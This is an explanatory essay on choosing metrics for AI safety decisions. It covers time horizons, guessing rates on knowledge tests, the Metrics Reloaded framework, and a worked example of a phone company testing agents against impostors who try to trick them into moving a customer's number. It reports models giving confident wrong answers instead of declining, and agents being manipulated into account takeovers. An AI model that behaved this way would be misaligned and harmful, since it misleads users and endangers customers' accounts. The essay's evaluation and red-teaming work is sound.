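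The horizon also depends on which tasks are used to measure it. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, with clear goals that a program can check, though its November update added some that need judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that models designed useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of 27 hours on checkable tasks would not reveal either weakness.

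### Wrong answers and admissions of ignorance

Tests of factual knowledge often report only accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly. A confident wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. Guessing can raise the score but never lower it, so a developer training for accuracy has a reason to make the model guess.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one costs λ points and declining to answer earns nothing. A model with a chance c of being right expects c − λ(1 − c) points from answering, which is above zero only if:

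c > λ / (1 + λ)

With no penalty for wrong answers, any guess is worth making. With a one-point penalty, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a nine-point penalty, only if it is more than 90% sure. The penalty should depend on the use, since a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong answer to a trivia question.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing separately in its AA-Omniscience test. It takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and calculates the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the firm ranked second overall. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from October, reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The models did not all run at the same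 effort setting, which may account for some of the difference.

Two models can have the same accuracy but very different guessing rates. Suppose each answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first has a guessing rate of 59%, so it answers 295 of the remaining 500 questions wrongly and declines 205. The second has a rate of 4%, so it gives 20 wrong answers and declines 480. The second model would be far safer for someone who can't check the answers.

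The guessing rate can also mislead when it is reported without accuracy, because it covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. A model with 90% accuracy and a 59% guessing rate gives 59 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, while one with 40% accuracy and an 11% guessing rate gives 66. The first model has the higher guessing rate but makes slightly fewer false statements because it knows more. Users who want to know how often a model will misinform them need the share of all questions that it answers wrongly or, if they see only the questions it answers, the share of its answers that are wrong.

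### Tracking progress and delegating work

Averages like these work well for tracking progress. If human times are wrong by the same factor on every task, every model's horizon is off by that factor and the doubling time doesn't change. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data with more uncertainty about the human times. A systematic error could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

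In its note on limitations, METR likewise treats the trend as the main result and warns against reading much into small differences between models. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was about 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. An evaluator could not use that estimate to rank the model against another with a horizon of six hours.

Models can also improve by unequal steps even when their time horizon doubles at a steady rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. For AI models, difficulty hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though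 both are tenfold increases.

The trend in time horizons isn't enough to decide which work to delegate. According to METR's note, a 50% horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can hand over all shorter tasks, because some are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work an AI can take over. An agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure may take a person longer to fix.

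Agents' success rates also vary between kinds of work at the same company. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own agents. They completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. An average over all three would be little help to a manager deciding whether to let agents change that software.

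Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. At 80% success, Naam's estimates of METR horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. However, Naam extrapolated the METR horizons from scores on another capability index instead of using METR's own measurements. Real work may also include tasks that nobody could complete as described, which would shorten the internal horizons.

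*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and judged the results by the standard it sets for employees. None of the models met that standard, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index. The index can show which model is ahead, but leading it doesn't establish that a model is good enough for a particular job.

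Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone. If an airline let the agent handle 10,000 refund requests without review, it should expect about 1,000 failures. The airline could not estimate from the success rate alone how many of those would be polite refusals and how many would be payments to the wrong person.

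## How to choose metrics for a safety decision

An evaluator who starts from a familiar score can easily measure something irrelevant to the decision. In Metrics Reloaded, a framework developed by biomedical imaging researchers, users first describe their task, and that description determines which metrics are suitable. The framework covers only images, but many of its questions also apply to safety filters and AI agents.

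### How the experts reached agreement

The *Metrics reloaded* consortium used a Delphi process, in which experts answer repeated rounds of questionnaires and receive feedback between rounds. The process began in December 2020 with 30 experts and grew to 73 over five workshops and nine surveys. A core team wrote the surveys but didn't answer them. Smaller groups drafted advice for each kind of task to prevent the errors collected in a companion project, *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, which lists 37 sources of error.

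A public survey about the draft drew responses from 186 people in 2022. After their comments, the consortium added a metric from speech recognition called expected cost. It also added advice on calibration, which it had originally planned to leave out. The members then voted on ten flowcharts, each of which needed more than 75% agreement. Nine of them had at most 7% opposition in the first vote. The tenth, on calibration, needed two rounds of revision.

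Agreement among experts doesn't prove that the recommended metrics lead to better decisions. The consortium acknowledges that nobody can measure whether one set of metrics is better than another, so it relied on consensus, outside comments and trial runs on typical imaging tasks. About 66% of the members had a technical background, 24% a mixed one and 7% a clinical one, so people who build and test algorithms had more say than the doctors who use them.

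### The problem fingerprint

Before choosing metrics, the user answers a list of questions about the task, many of them yes-or-no. The answers form the problem fingerprint, which the user then follows through flowcharts to a set of metrics. The first two columns below summarize the fingerprint. The third extends it to AI safety, which the imaging experts did not cover.

| Part of the fingerprint | In imaging | In AI safety evaluation |
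|---|---|---|
| Kind of task | Classify an image, mark a region or find separate objects | Judge a response, a step, a run or a conversation |
| What the user needs | Exact outlines, volumes or positions, and which errors are worse | Which failures would change the decision, and how much harm each does |
| Target | Size, variation in size, shape | Severity of incidents, and how many steps they spread over |
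| Data | Prevalence, disagreement between annotators, several images per patient | Prevalence in real use, errors by the judge, prompts from one template |
| Output | Whether the software gives confidence scores or may mark nothing | Whether the system gives confidence scores, refuses or stops early |

Two users of the same software can need different metrics. A doctor planning radiotherapy needs exact outlines to spare healthy tissue, while a biologist tracking moving cells mainly needs their centers. For the same reason, the consortium advises against choosing a metric just because developers trained the model on it.

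For small structures, the main advice is to treat the task as finding objects instead of marking voxels. Evaluators should also accept a smaller overlap as a match, because otherwise a small lesion can count as missed when its outline is only slightly too tight. If sizes vary widely, they should report results by size group.

If the user still needs outlines and the reference is unreliable, the consortium recommends a boundary score, usually surface Dice. That score is informative only if its tolerance is small compared with the lesions. The consortium generally recommends several metrics of different kinds, because reporting two similar metrics, such as Dice and IoU, adds almost no information over reporting one.

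### When errors have different costs

Expected cost handles errors of unequal importance. For a filter with recall R and false positive rate F, at prevalence π, it is:

expected cost per case = π × (1 − R) × cost of a miss + (1 − π) × F × cost of a false alarm

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and a filter can run at either of two thresholds. The lower threshold gives 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and the higher one gives 60% and 0.1%. Out of a million prompts, the filter misses 200 harmful ones and wrongly flags 9,990 harmless ones at the lower threshold. At the higher threshold, it misses 400 and wrongly flags 999. The lower threshold is better only if a miss is more than about 45 times as bad as a false positive.

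Expected cost is an average that weights errors by severity, so enough minor errors can outweigh a grave one. It suits errors that the evaluator is willing to trade off against each other, but grave failures need a separate limit.

### What researchers have adopted since

The framework is now easier to use than its long publications suggest. *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein, 2025) describes an online tool, shortcuts for 21 common uses and standard code for the metrics in MONAI, an open software library for medical AI. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) presents an AI agent whose prompt contains the framework's rules for classification. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) reports that participants in a workshop on trustworthy medical AI considered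 the framework an important step toward standardized evaluation.

There is less evidence that everyday practice has changed. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) found that 94.8% of segmentation papers at MICCAI 2023, a leading conference, reported Dice, and that over half of the papers it examined gave no estimate of uncertainty. Those papers came out before the framework was published in a journal in 2024, so they can't show what effect it had afterward.

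*Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 46 papers on surgical AI from MICCAI 2023 with 89 from 2025 and found no systematic improvement. The share of papers that did not make clear whether the test set was untouched rose from 37% to 74%. The comparison covers only surgery, and a single reader checked the 2025 papers with a simplified procedure.

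The same project, with 92 experts, extends the framework's approach to surgical video. Surgical video is closer to agent evaluation because an operation is a long sequence in which the dangerous moments may be brief. On one set of operations, the median Dice score for outlining instruments was 0.34 lower in frames where instruments crossed than in all frames. The project's advice includes failure triggers, which are conditions that rule out deployment however good the averages are.

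### A procedure for AI safety evaluation

The same approach gives a procedure with eight steps:

1. State the decision, the options and the results that would change the choice. "Is the agent safe?" is too vague, but "May the agent change accounts without staff approval?" is specific enough.
2. Choose the unit of harm, such as a person, an account or an incident. It may differ from the unit of the test, such as a conversation.
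3. List the groups that must not be averaged together. A group belongs on the list if a bad result there would change the decision even when every other result was good.
4. Estimate how common each group is in real use.
5. Set the cost of each kind of error, or at least the ratio between costs, and record who set it.
6. Choose the operating point with data that are not part of the final test.
7. Choose a small set of scores that measure different things.
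8. Fix limits for grave failures before running the test.

The fourth step has a precedent in *BIAS* (Maier-Hein, Martel and colleagues, 2019), a reporting guideline for imaging challenges. The guideline distinguishes the patients in the test data from those the software is meant for, because a test may contain equal numbers of malignant and benign cases even though they are not equally common in practice.

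For the seventh step, *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* recommends separate verdicts on task success, policy compliance, visible risk and refusal. In its pilot, 46 of 54 outputs complied with policy, but only 36 fully succeeded at the task. A single pass-or-fail verdict would not show whether a model had been unsafe or merely unhelpful.

The limits in the last step should be stricter for worse failures. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that safety claims need stronger evidence the more severe and irreversible a failure would be. In Navaie's pilot sample of ten alignment papers, four reported worst-case or adversarial results and none cited an independent check of its central claim. These counts give only a rough idea of the field because the sample was small and only one person read the papers.

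### A customer-service agent with access to accounts

Suppose a mobile phone company wants an AI agent to handle a million customer conversations a year. It must decide whether to let the agent change accounts without staff approval and, if so, which of two candidates, X or Y, to use.

The most serious risk is that an impostor persuades the agent to move a customer's phone number to a new SIM card and can then receive the customer's login codes. The unit of harm is therefore an account taken over, and the unit of the test is a conversation. The company's records show whether a number moved, so no language model has to judge these cases.

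The company defines three groups:

| Group | Share of real use | Conversations in the test | Cost of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 90% | 2,000 | $4 for staff to follow up |
| Billing disputes | 9.8% | 1,000 | $40 for a wrong refund or charge |
| Impostors | 0.2% | 1,000 | No price, but a fixed limit |

The company decides to accept at most ten takeovers a year. It expects 2,000 attempts a year, so the agent may fail on at most 0.5% of them. The company requires 95% confidence that the true rate is below that. In a test of 1,000 independent attempts, one takeover gives an upper bound of 0.47% and two give 0.63%, so the agent passes only if there is at most one takeover.

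With this limit, the company will sometimes reject a good agent. An agent whose true failure rate is 0.1% has about a 26% chance of failing at least twice in 1,000 attempts. With 3,000 attempts, the company could allow eight failures, and such an agent would almost always pass.

A filter also checks every conversation and sends suspicious ones to staff. The company uses older conversations to set a threshold that flags 1% of legitimate customers. If the filter catches 80% of impostors, staff will get about 32 alerts a day, with roughly six false alarms for each correct one. On the test, where a quarter of the conversations involve impostors, 96% of the alerts would be correct, so that figure is a poor guide to the workload in real use.

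The company writes all of this down and then tests both agents with the filter on:

| Result | Limit | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers in 1,000 attempts | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Upper bound on the takeover rate | 0.5% | 1.57% | 0.47% |
| Ordinary requests handled correctly | At least 90% | 95% | 92% |
| Disputes handled correctly | At least 85% | 90% | 88% |
| Success at real-use prevalence | None | 94.5% | 91.6% |
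| Yearly cost of ordinary and dispute errors | None | $572,000 | $758,400 |

Agent X's overall success rate is 2.9 points higher, which is more than the margin of error of about 1.4 points. But the agent exceeds the takeover limit, so the company rejects it. The difference in takeovers is also unlikely to be due to chance. If both agents were equally vulnerable, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would happen only about 2% of the time.

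Agent Y meets the limits, but the company also has a red team spend two weeks trying to take over accounts. Any method that works repeatedly would block the release, but the team finds none.

The final report recommends agent Y, with the filter at the tested threshold. It includes the whole table and states that meeting the takeover limit costs about $186,000 a year in extra errors. It also states that the test results are consistent with up to about nine takeovers a year, assuming impostors make 2,000 attempts a year and use methods like those in the test. With 10,000 attempts, the upper bound would be 47. The company therefore counts both attempts and takeovers after release, and restores staff approval if either exceeds a level stated in the report.

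### What to report beside each metric

Most metrics are useful for some decision, as long as the failures they discount don't matter for it or appear elsewhere in the report.

| Metric | What it discounts | When that is harmless | What to report beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image Dice or IoU | Small lesions | Each image has one large structure, or only total volume matters | Recall by lesion size |
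| CC-Dice | False alarms, especially near large lesions | A doctor can dismiss them quickly | Lesion precision, and false alarms on scans without lesions |
| Lesion F1 | Poor outlines that still count as a match | Treatment depends only on which lesions exist | The matching threshold and the quality of outlines |
| HD95 | The largest 5% of boundary errors | Those errors are stray marks | The number of missed lesions |
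| Mean average precision | How dangerous each missed object is | All objects matter about equally | Misses weighted by likely harm |
| Accuracy or another pooled average | Groups with few test items | The test matches real use and all errors cost the same | Results for each group |
| Per-group average | How common each group is | Every group deserves equal weight | The overall rate at real-use prevalence |
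| AUROC | Results at strict thresholds | Nobody has chosen a threshold, and a wide range is plausible | Recall and precision at the intended threshold |
| Attack success rate | How severe each success is | All the forbidden outputs do similar harm | Attempts per request, and results by hazard |
| Violation rate per step | How violations are spread over runs | Each step carries its own separate risk | The share of runs with a violation |
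| Mean task success | Severity, and inconsistency between runs | Someone checks the work before it has any effect | The number of grave failures, and success on every repeated run |
| 50% time horizon | Failures on shorter tasks | The purpose is to track progress | Success rates on the work that the model will do |

### Small groups and noisy scores

Results for small groups are noisy, which is a fair criticism of detailed reporting. A pooled score has a narrower margin of error, but it doesn't measure performance on those groups. If the phone company had tested 4,000 random conversations, it would have measured the overall success rate precisely, but only about eight conversations would have involved impostors, too few to estimate the takeover rate with any precision.

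Evaluators can instead oversample the rare group and then weight the results by real-use prevalence, as the phone company does. This makes the overall estimate only slightly less precise. The margin of error on agent X's success rate is about 0.9 points, compared with 0.7 for a random sample of the same size.

Confidence intervals must also account for related test items. In the surgical study, Reinke and colleagues first calculated the intervals as if every video frame were independent, then recalculated them treating frames from the same operation as related. This made the interval for Dice 2.3 times as wide, and the interval for average precision in recognizing surgical actions 13.3 times as wide.

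The 54 outputs in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* came from only 18 test items. Once the uncertainty intervals accounted for this, the pilot could not show for four of the six kinds of judgment that the language-model judge did better than one that always gives the same label.

### Many scores and selective reporting

An evaluator with many scores can pick the flattering ones. If two systems are equally good and each of 20 independent scores has a 5% chance of favoring one system by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one score will.

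Evaluators should publish the groups, scores, weights and limits before the test. Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend publishing an imaging challenge's complete design in advance. They cite an analysis in which challenge reports covered a median of 62% of the 53 details that experts considered relevant, and often omitted how the organizers turned scores into a ranking. Evaluators can still add scores afterward if they label them as additions.

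Dozens of limits are too many, even if evaluators fix the scores in advance. A good system with a 95% chance of meeting each of ten independent limits has only about a 60% chance of meeting all ten. Strict limits are best kept for severe failures and tested with enough cases that a good system will usually pass.

### When people still want a single ranking

Buyers and managers often need a single ranking of systems, which separate scores don't provide. An evaluator can first exclude every system that breaks a limit, then rank the rest by expected loss and publish the weights used to calculate it. The evaluator should also test whether other reasonable weights would change the ranking, and report the result.

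Such changes are common enough to check for. In the surgical study, Reinke and colleagues ranked ten algorithms by their near-worst results, first over all frames and then with five other ways of grouping the frames by operation and phase. The algorithm that ranked first over all frames lost first place under four of the five groupings and tied for it under the fifth.

If the phone company sets no limit on takeovers, it can calculate the cost per takeover at which its ranking of the two agents changes. Agent X would save $186,400 a year in other errors compared with agent Y but cause about 16 more takeovers, so X is cheaper only if a takeover costs less than about $11,650. If reasonable estimates of that cost run from $2,000 to $50,000, the ranking depends on which estimate the company uses.

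### Who sets the weights

Counting every lesion or hazard equally is a value judgment, and so is counting every voxel or prompt equally. For this reason, *Metrics reloaded* treats the importance of a class and its prevalence as separate questions. Equal weights are a reasonable starting point when nobody knows which group matters more, but they can't replace a judgment about harm.

Weighting the three groups equally would not have helped the phone company. Agent X would still lead agent Y, by 94.7% to 93.3%, because X is ahead by 3 points on ordinary requests and 2 points on disputes, while Y is ahead by only 0.8 points on impostors. If ordinary requests and disputes still had equal weights, impostors would need more than three quarters of the total weight for Y to lead.

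The costs in the example also fall on different people. The company pays for follow-up calls, but a customer whose account is taken over may lose savings. If the company sets the weights alone, it has a reason to give customers' losses too little weight. Customers, or a regulator acting for them, should therefore have a say in the takeover limit before the company sees which agent would pass.
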